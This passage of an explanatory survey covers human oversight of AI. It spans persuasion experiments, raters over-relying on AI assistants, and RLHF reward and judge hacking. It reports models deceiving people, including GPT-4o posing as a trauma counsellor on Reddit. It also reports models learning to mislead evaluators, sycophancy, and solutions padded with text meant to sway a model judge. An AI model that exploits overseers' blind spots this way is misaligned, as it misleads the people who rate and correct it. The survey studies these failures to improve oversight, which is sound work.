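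Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". The participants volunteer to read long messages, and probably don't hold their opinions very strongly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. The experimenters largely accept this, and mention in their papers that such long conversations would be difficult to reproduce with unpaid people.

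Linch (2026) raises a more general doubt in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. Linch finds the experiments contrived and gives more weight to the apparent lack of effects in the real world. Linch's best guess is that AI is better at persuasion than an average person but worse than an average professional. Persuasion here includes much more than argument, such as building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies, so the guess is compatible with AI being better than professionals at a 14-minute text conversation.

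Linch also describes a case in which AI did better outside the laboratory. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the forum, and GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich then secretly let GPT-4o post on the forum itself, where it reached about the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. It also lied about its identity, for instance by posing as a trauma counsellor, which it could not do in the OpenAI test. The people on this forum had asked for arguments, so getting their attention was not an obstacle. The sceptics therefore seem right about elections so far, but mainly because most voters never read what AI writes.

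### An overseer has to read

An overseer has no such protection, because reading what an AI has written is a rater's job, and developers pay for it just as the researchers paid their participants. The fading of the effect doesn't help much either. An overseer usually gives a verdict right after reading, when the AI's measured effect was 12.9 points, and the verdict will already have been used in training by the time the effect shrinks to 1.9 points.

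However, the political experiments do not measure whether AI makes people's judgement better or worse. Questions of UK policy have no agreed right answer, so the experiments could not record a false approval rate, and a 13-point shift in average agreement can't be converted into one. The AI models also had instructions to persuade and faced no opponent. A rater's assistant normally has no such instructions, although training on people's approval might also push it to persuade. In a debate, it would face an opponent.

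The format also matters. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A judge who questions a consultant is closer to having the conversation, while a rater who reads a summary is closer to reading the message.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to the overseer's job. The researchers paid people for correct answers to ten two-option quiz questions. While they worked, most of them chatted with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers secretly assigned this partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and they paid the human partners for succeeding. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that its input "may or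 may not be helpful". They were not allowed to search the web.

| Partner argued for | Quiz takers who followed Claude | Quiz takers who followed a human |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude was more persuasive in both directions, but its advantage was about three times as large for wrong answers. If partners argue for the right answer half the time, these figures mean that quiz takers answered about 71% of the questions correctly with Claude and 75% with a human. In the terms of the earlier worked example, a quiz taker's agreement roughly doubled the odds that the partner's answer was right when the partner was Claude, and multiplied them by 2.4 when the partner was human. Quiz takers did worse with Claude even though they had been warned and had a financial reason to be careful.

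Still, most quiz takers resisted most of the wrong answers, and some who gave a wrong answer would have chosen it anyway. Claude's influence also weakened over the ten questions, while the human partners' did not. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people finding out that Claude was unreliable. An overseer might also find out that an assistant is unreliable, but would have far fewer chances to do so if it were wrong one time in twenty than if it were wrong half the time. An overseer who becomes more suspicious of every answer will also reject more right ones.

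Knowing that they are judging an AI's work may make overseers less guarded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. Overseers aren't trying to convince the AI either, but they do need to come up with objections.

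Knowing the subject helps people resist AI persuasion only a little, at least in politics. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more.

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which researchers watched 72 consultants from the firm BCG try to check the answers of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The harder the consultants pushed, the more intensely the model defended its answers. Walsh advises people to check an AI's answers outside the chat. The model's arguments can't change a figure that a consultant looks up independently.

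## Over-reliance and confirmation bias in assisted overseers

Checking an AI's answer independently protects overseers only if they weigh what they find fairly. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people read an AI's answer to a hard question and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. When the answer was wrong, the checking on average made them more confident in it.

Over-reliance means following an assistant when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. Both are outcomes with many possible causes, including haste, a misread source, automation bias and confirmation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to anything that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, whether or not the belief came from a machine.

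Suppose the strawberry sentence is accurate, but the assistant calls it inaccurate and quotes the article that puts the vitamin C between 5 and 50 milligrams. A rater with automation bias accepts this without opening the government database. A rater with confirmation bias opens the database, sees the figure of 58.8 milligrams, and decides that it must come from unusually good strawberries. Both raters over-rely on the assistant. Extra time might help the first rater, but the second might only use it to explain away more evidence.

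Now suppose the assistant correctly calls the sentence accurate, but a rater has always believed that strawberries are little more than water and sugar. This rater also dismisses the 58.8 milligrams and trusts the assistant too little. Confirmation bias can therefore cause under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

A single mistake doesn't prove over-reliance, because the rater might have made it without help. Jain and colleagues therefore check whether assisted raters make more mistakes than unassisted raters when the assistant is wrong. They measure under-reliance differently, by counting every mistake assisted raters make when the assistant is right. By that measure, raters nearly always under-rely to some extent, so the two figures aren't comparable. Sophie Bridgers, who co-led the study, explains in her talk *Scalable Oversight* that they separate the cases where the assistant is right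 from those where it is wrong because a rise in average accuracy can hide the harm from over-reliance, as in the earlier worked example.

### When the AI is better than the person

Psychologists and computer scientists studied people with AI advisers for years before anyone applied the idea to scalable oversight. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

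The gain of AI-assisted overseers over people working alone is weaker evidence of good oversight than it looks, because an overseer who copies every answer from a better AI without checking any of them also outperforms people working alone.

The results depended heavily on which partner was better at the task. When people were better, the human-AI combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks, using an AI that was right 73% of the time on both of the tasks below.

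| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, scalable oversight is at a disadvantage, because it is meant for tasks on which the AI may be better than its overseers.

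Explanations and confidence scores, the usual remedies, made no significant difference on average. But *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a later reanalysis of the same experiments, found that explanations were associated with gains over the better of the human or AI alone when participants learned afterwards whether they had been right, and with losses when they didn't. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this is only suggestive. Overseers could get such feedback on practice questions, but not on work that nobody can check.

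Most of these experiments involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and many predate modern chatbots. Recchia and colleagues point out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, don't show the overall loss. The average is therefore weak evidence about any particular assistant, but it is a good reason to compare an assisted overseer with the AI alone as well as with an unassisted person.

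### CriticGPT

In an early attempt to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes, mainly in computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so they knew where the mistakes were. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

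In another condition, reviewers started from CriticGPT's draft. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of unaided reviewers, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews but more than those of unaided reviewers, so the reviewers had removed only some of the critic's mistakes.

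McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique and agreed in 24% of these cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave only 6% of them a similarly low rating.

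The gap suggests that CriticGPT found real problems that raters had missed, but it probably overstates how many. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. The test also had no answer key, so persuading a reviewer of an invented problem counted as a success. McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the assisted reviews to see whether it improved. They assumed that catching more bugs would help, and noted that critics might introduce new, consistent biases into the ratings.

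### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues used an answer key to find out where people could still help a better AI. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. They trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to check the sentences and write reports like the one on the strawberry sentence.

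The AI made 50 attempts to rate each sentence. After discarding the badly formatted attempts, the researchers took the most common verdict as the AI's rating and the share of attempts that agreed with it as the AI's confidence, which could range from 50% to 100%.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters working without help were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority view was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority view was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's on all the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

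This division of labour leaves people unable to correct many of the AI's mistakes. The percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 111 of them among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 or so were on sentences where the AI was more confident, which no person rated. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so it might work slightly less well on new ones.

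### Evidence with and without a verdict

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with those 280 sentences, although people were already better at them than the AI. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right in three of the groups. The last figure follows from the other two in its row.

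| What the raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Searches and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Searches, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were the most accurate of the three groups when the AI was right and by far the least accurate when it was wrong. Overall, they were still slightly more accurate than unassisted raters, though the difference could be chance. They over-relied on the AI even though a tutorial had told them to be critical of it.

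The same figures show how strongly a rater's agreement with the AI indicates that the AI is right. Unassisted raters reached the AI's verdict 71.3% of the time when it was right and about 38.5% of the time when it was wrong, so their agreement multiplied the odds that the AI was right by about 1.9. The multiplier was about 2.2 for raters who saw only searches and quotations, but about 1.6 for those who also saw the reasoning and verdicts, so this last group was a less useful check on the AI than the unassisted raters.

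The quotations probably worked better alone because an AI can find good sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. An assistant that wrongly calls the strawberry sentence inaccurate may well have found the relevant entry in the government database. Raters who see only the quotations can use that entry, but the assistant's argument that the sentence is inaccurate would give them a reason to discount it. A program also checked that each quotation matched the search results word for word, whereas no program could check in the same way that the reasoning was sound.

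This matters more because the AI had low confidence on these 280 sentences. Its own attempts disagreed most on them, so its conclusions were especially likely to be wrong. However, Jain and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly. They sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, even for raters who never saw that verdict, rather than by whether the quotations were misleading.

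The other displays help to narrow down what did the harm:

- The overall verdict with a confidence score, but no reasoning, also caused over-reliance, though the evidence for this is weaker.
- With the verdict alone, raters did somewhat worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.
- Raw search results, without selected quotations, made no detectable difference, although raters spent longer on them than on any other display.
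- Two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts caused no over-reliance, but they didn't help when the AI was right either. Overall accuracy was 64.9%. The AI had no training in arguing both sides, and raters faced twice as much text as in the next longest display, so they may have ignored it.

The harm from showing reasoning with verdicts is better established than the benefit of quotations. The harm was large and appeared again in a separate test with paid bonuses. The benefit was the only significant improvement in overall accuracy among nine comparisons, and it was modest enough that it could plausibly be due to chance. Quotations also didn't clearly outperform most of the other displays.

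To collect enough ratings for majority votes, the researchers ran the quotation display again with 264 people. The majority vote was correct on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and combining these verdicts with the AI's on the remaining sentences gave 91.3% accuracy overall. But people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice.

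### Practice and bonuses

A later round of experiments suggests that practice was a large part of it. By then, unassisted raters from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% at the start. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, more often than the original raters had been with quotations.

Quotations no longer detectably helped or hurt these raters. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, lowered their accuracy on the sentences the AI was uncertain about from 74.1% to 70.0%. When the AI rated the sentences it was confident about and a human majority rated the rest, overall accuracy was 90.3% with unassisted raters, 90.5% with quotations and 88.9% with the fullest display. Perhaps the practised raters had learned to find good sources themselves, so they had little to gain from the assistant, but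 its mistakes could still mislead them.

A developer could therefore test an assistant on new raters, find that it helps, and still be using it a few months later, after it has become useless or harmful. Jain and colleagues call the benefit of combining people and AI a "moving target" for this reason.

In another test, raters who got at least 80% of their sentences right received a bonus equal to their hourly rate. Among unassisted raters, the bonus improved accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%, but did not improve overall accuracy. Among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, over-reliance was as clear as before. Raters who saw quotations no longer had a significant advantage over unassisted raters, because unassisted raters did slightly better with a bonus and raters with quotations did not. The bonus seems to have made people try harder without making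 them better at noticing when the assistant was wrong.

### Reading the AI's answer before checking it

Recchia and colleagues studied a harder situation, in which overseers know the AI's answer and know that the AI is usually right. Their questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar modelled on formal logic. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI answered 75% of them correctly.

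In a preliminary experiment, 192 online workers each answered four questions, one of which the AI had got wrong when asked directly. The AI was a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Participants gave a probability for each answer, chatted with the AI for as long as they liked, and then gave a new probability. They couldn't search the web, but they received advice on cross-examining the AI, such as restarting the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself.

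Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it. The AI's own accuracy was 75%, so participants would have done better by copying its direct answers. On the question the AI got wrong, only 72 of the 192 participants finished with the right answer, fewer than the 96 expected from random guessing.

In 20 of those 72 successful conversations, the AI happened to argue for the right answer. In 40, participants caught it in a contradiction or worked out the answer by combining its responses to different questions. In several of the other 12, participants succeeded by accident, for instance by entering the opposite of what they meant. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work well against an AI whose mistakes were consistent or that was good at deceiving people.

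Half of the participants also read two short AI-written arguments before the chat, one for each answer. This made them less inclined to follow the AI. On average, the chat multiplied the odds they gave to the AI's direct answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for the other participants. They were also more accurate when that answer was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the difference in overall accuracy, 73% against 69%, could be due to chance. However, the probabilities they gave were less accurate on average, probably because the AI they doubted was usually right.

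Some participants knew they could win £6, and this made no detectable difference. But the bonus depended on whether another copy of the AI became more accurate by imitating their way of questioning, not on their own answers, and nobody won it.

### More confident after research

The main experiment gave people access to the web and much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability, read an answer written by a 2023 version of GPT-4, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a final probability.

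Half of the participants also received six research questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, the model might suggest looking up the exact meaning of a particular verb. This guidance did not help. Participants were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it. Both groups moved equally far toward the AI's answer when it was wrong, but the group with guidance moved less when it was right. The guidance seems to have increased under-reliance without reducing over-reliance.

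For the 12 problems the AI got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions meant to guide non-experts were likely to lead them toward the right answer. Even among the questions the model had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. A model that can't identify the error in its answer may also be unable to direct someone to it.

More worryingly, participants in both groups were on average more confident in the AI's answer after their research than just after reading it, even when that answer was wrong. Many wrote that they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it. One admitted to leaning toward its answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

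If research is informative and people weigh it correctly, it should on average reduce the log-odds they give to wrong answers, the measure Recchia and colleagues used. A careful person will still sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, because it can be reasonable to trust an answer more after a search turns up nothing against it. But an average increase across many wrong answers means that something misled these people, either the evidence they found or how they weighed it.

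Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. Participants may have become more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. For example, a legal answer can cite three real rules but apply the wrong one, so someone who confirms that all three exist has learned little about whether the answer is correct.

But the 12 questions the AI got wrong might also be especially deceptive for people without training, who would find material online that points to the wrong answer. Twelve questions are too few to rule this out. The best comparison would be with people who researched the same 12 questions without seeing an AI's answer. Ten people researched all 48 questions without AI and were right 73% of the time, but this overall figure doesn't show how they did on those 12.

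Two of those ten people were right nearly 90% of the time, more often than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, this could easily be luck, but it is consistent with the idea that seeing the AI's answer brings the accuracy of both strong and weak researchers closer to the AI's 75%.

Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem here either. The first 67 participants received a fixed payment for each question, and the guidance slightly lowered their accuracy. The other 39 could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, and the guidance had no detectable effect on their accuracy. Doing research still made these 39 more confident in wrong answers. The researchers changed the instructions when they added the bonus, so comparing the two groups gives only weak evidence of the bonus's effect.

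### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

These results are much less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, whose 2022 experiment is often cited as evidence that people can get reliable answers from an unreliable AI. Their participants chatted with a model built by Anthropic and answered exam questions on many subjects, as well as the timed story questions mentioned earlier.

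| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People assisted by the AI clearly did better than people or the AI alone, but each task had only four participants. Bowman and colleagues had excluded one other person from each of the two tasks for doing so well without help that they could hardly count as a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers would not, although the participants' accuracy barely improved over time.

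The participants were also overconfident. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers to the exam questions, the group often had 99% confidence in an answer, the highest the scale allowed, but only 81% of those answers were right. The researchers saw participants accept false claims that sounded plausible, and did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use.

Recchia and colleagues examined the transcripts to find out where the gains had come from. On the exam questions, longer conversations tended to end in fewer right answers, the opposite of what one might expect if participants had succeeded by questioning the AI closely. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

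Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the AI told them. In a rough calculation for the exam's four-option questions, a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will get about 57% right, as the unassisted participants did. If the same person copies an AI that is right 57% of the time instead of guessing, the score rises to about 76%, close to the assisted participants' 75.4%.

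The close match may be a coincidence, since real people have hunches as well as knowledge. The message counts are also ambiguous, because people probably send more messages about harder questions and get more of those wrong regardless. But the calculation shows that people can improve this much without being able to spot the AI's mistakes. It also shows why the strategy is a poor basis for oversight, since a person who defers whenever they don't know the answer approves every wrong answer on those questions. As AI learns more of what people know, they can correct it on fewer questions.

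The story questions don't fit this explanation. Nobody could know the answers in advance, and the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. One participant's most reliable strategy was to ask the AI for a quotation containing the answer and check it against the story. This resembles the display that worked best for new raters in Jain and colleagues' experiments.

### What an assistant should show

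These experiments suggest that an assistant should find material for overseers to check and withhold its conclusion, at least until they have reached their own. If overseers have to see a conclusion, putting an argument for the opposite answer beside it may help. Opposing arguments made people less likely to follow a wrong AI in the preliminary experiment of Recchia and colleagues, and removed the over-reliance that a single full report caused in the experiments of Jain and colleagues.

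The two studies differ on how much this reduces accuracy when the AI is right. Recchia and colleagues found no loss, while Jain's raters lost all the benefit of a correct AI. Recchia's participants read two short arguments and could then question the AI about them, whereas Jain's raters had two long reports and nobody to ask. This may be enough to explain the different results.

Another common suggestion is to have overseers record a verdict before they see the AI's, and some earlier experiments found that this reduces over-reliance. But all of Recchia's participants gave a probability first and still followed the AI. Their initial estimates were little better than chance, so they had hardly any opinion of their own to defend. The technique is more likely to help overseers who already know something about the subject.

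Jain and colleagues found that people could improve on the AI, while Recchia and colleagues found that they couldn't. The results probably differ because Jain's raters contributed only where they were already better than the AI, whereas Recchia's participants had to judge everything, including subjects they knew nothing about. This fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found across earlier experiments. The raters' advantage may not last, because all of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and ordinary raters would probably outperform a current model on fewer sentences. Developers would also need questions with known answers to identify those sentences.

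Researchers can hide an AI's conclusion from the overseer only when it is the assistant's verdict and not the work under review. Jain's raters judged a chatbot's sentence, so the researchers could leave out the assistant's separate verdict on it. In Recchia's main experiment, overseers had to read the AI's answer because that was what they were reviewing. Sometimes the overseer can even guess the answer beforehand. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who must decide whether a powerful AI is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human goals. The evaluator knows what the AI will claim, knows that it is right about most other things, and may work for a company that would like the claim to be true. These remain reasons to believe the AI even if an assistant leaves out its own verdict.

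## When training exploits the overseer's mistakes

Jain, Recchia and their colleagues took the AI's answers as given and measured how well people judged them. But during training, the answers change in response to the verdicts. An overseer who judges a model's ordinary answers well may do much worse after the model has been trained for a long time to win that overseer's approval. The model can learn to win approval through the overseer's errors instead of through correct work, which researchers call reward hacking, or judge hacking when the reward comes from a judge.

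### Selecting answers for approval

Suppose a model can write 1,000 different answers to a question, all equally likely at first, and 900 of them are right. The overseer approves right answers 80% of the time. Of the 100 wrong answers, 90 have visible flaws and pass a third of the time, while the other 10 hit a blind spot and always pass. Overall, the overseer approves 40% of wrong answers and judges correctly 78% of the time, just like the unaided overseer in the earlier worked example.

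Training for approval makes a model more likely to give answers that are often approved and less likely to give others. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, the trained model gives an answer y with a probability proportional to p(y) × e^(βr(y)), where p(y) is the answer's probability before this training, r(y) is its reward, which could be its chance of approval, and β measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers.

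| β | Right answers | Wrong answers that always pass | Other wrong answers | Average approval | Accurate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% | 9% | 76% | 78% |
| 5 | 96.2% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 80% | 78% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 7.6% | 0.1% | 81% | 74% |
| 20 | 62.2% | 37.8% | under 0.1% | 88% | 50% |
| 30 | 18.2% | 81.8% | under 0.1% | 96% | 15% |

A little training helps, because it removes the answers with visible flaws. After that, the model can gain more approval only by replacing right answers, which pass 80% of the time, with the ten wrong answers that always pass. The overseer's standards stay the same and approval rises throughout, so a developer who watched only approval would see what looked like steady progress while the share of right answers fell from 96% to 18%.

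Shrinking the blind spot only delays the problem. If it contains ten wrong answers, they overtake the right ones at a β of about 22.5. If it contains only one, this happens at about 34. Approving every right answer would help more, because the ten wrong answers would then have no advantage. An overseer who rejects right answers therefore also makes judge hacking more likely.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the original model's answers. The exponential gives so much weight to very high rewards that a few rare answers can determine whether the behaviour becomes more common. A behaviour that lowers the reward on average can therefore become less common under weak training and more common under strong training,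 as wrong answers do in the table.

Reward models have the same weakness as the overseers they imitate. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have a low error on its test data and still produce a model that behaves badly, mainly because training shifts the model toward answers that were rare in those data. A low enough error rules out such bad behavior, but in the example, a test on 100 random answers would include only about one of the ten that matter.

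In practice, developers penalise a model for straying far from its original behaviour, which keeps β down, but they can't tell from approval alone when β is too high.

### People judging a model before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported the first systematic evidence that this happens with human evaluators. They trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs to solve coding problems.

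For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the story answers. They could read the story but had only three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

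| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval of all answers (points) | False approval rate before RLHF | False approval rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. The false approval rates cover only problems that a model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so they don't reflect a change in which problems it failed. After RLHF, the wrong answers about stories contradicted themselves less and came with more convincing invented evidence. The wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

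The evaluators tried about as hard in both conditions. They used the full three minutes on the stories, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. Depending on the set-up, 71% to 90% of them made more mistakes when judging outputs produced after RLHF, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. Other models, trained on actual correctness, got better at the tasks, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

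### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that training on the stories could hardly have rewarded correctness. The code cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88% of cases the model lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model was not given the story at all. This left the model little to learn except persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues ran the code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

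They then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full stories. They also used a newer model that could fit the full stories, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model didn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not fully explain the reward hacking.

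Wen and colleagues, whose paper hadn't mentioned the limited information, replied that it was part of the design, since raters who are short of time can't check long texts either. The reply is partly reasonable, because scalable oversight is meant for overseers who can't check everything. But they didn't explain why the model itself should be unable to read the story. This matters because the worrying case is a model that could give the right answer but gives a more convincing wrong one.

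Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two set-ups, so the measurements on people still stand. The programming result is probably more reliable, because the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. But a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. The experiments show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained on a poor reward, but are weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

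### Sycophancy

Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and they note that models have misled in products trained on users' feedback. The best-known form is sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's beliefs even when they are false. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), had become too flattering to be reliable.

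Sycophancy can arise through the same selection as in the worked example. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, agreement earns reward whether or not the user is right. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and, for each, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of replies, the results became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others.

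A model can please an evaluator in ways other than flattery. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, RLHF also made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language more common.

### Training against a model judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that could learn either to solve its task or to fool its judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human rater. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed the same throughout. It voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right, and the reward was the share of votes in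 favour. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

They compared three arrangements:

- **Speaker alone:** The model writes a solution and the judge votes on it.
- **Speaker and critic:** A critic first adds a short critique of the solution. The critic's reward is one minus the speaker's.
- **Speaker, critic and rebuttal:** The speaker also replies to the critique before the judge votes.

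A single model learned to play both speaker and critic. For comparison, the researchers trained another speaker directly on the answer key, as if it had a perfect judge.

They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge approves *a* right answers and rejects *b*, and approves *c* wrong answers and rejects *d*, the coefficient is (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth. In the worked example, the overseer's coefficient starts at 0.28 and drops to −0.29 by the time β reaches 20, when the answers the overseer approves are more likely to be wrong than the ones the overseer rejects.

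With the speaker alone, the reward kept rising while the judge's reliability steadily fell. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, much as in the worked example. The speaker's solutions increasingly included text that was meant to influence the judge and did not help solve the problem. The most common kind appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

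With a critic, the judge remained reliable much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. The two-point gain is small and comes from pooling three runs without a critic and four with one. The stability is more useful, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Training with a critic was slower, partly because only half of each batch went toward improving the speaker's solutions.

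Two other results suggest that judge hacking is easy to learn. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, a speaker trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems, but a speaker trained to please the judge could still do so fairly well. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. They also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, hoping that a correct one would expose the flaws in the other, but the speaker hacked this judge even faster. That test was preliminary, but RLHF usually relies on such comparisons.

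### Critics can hack the judge too

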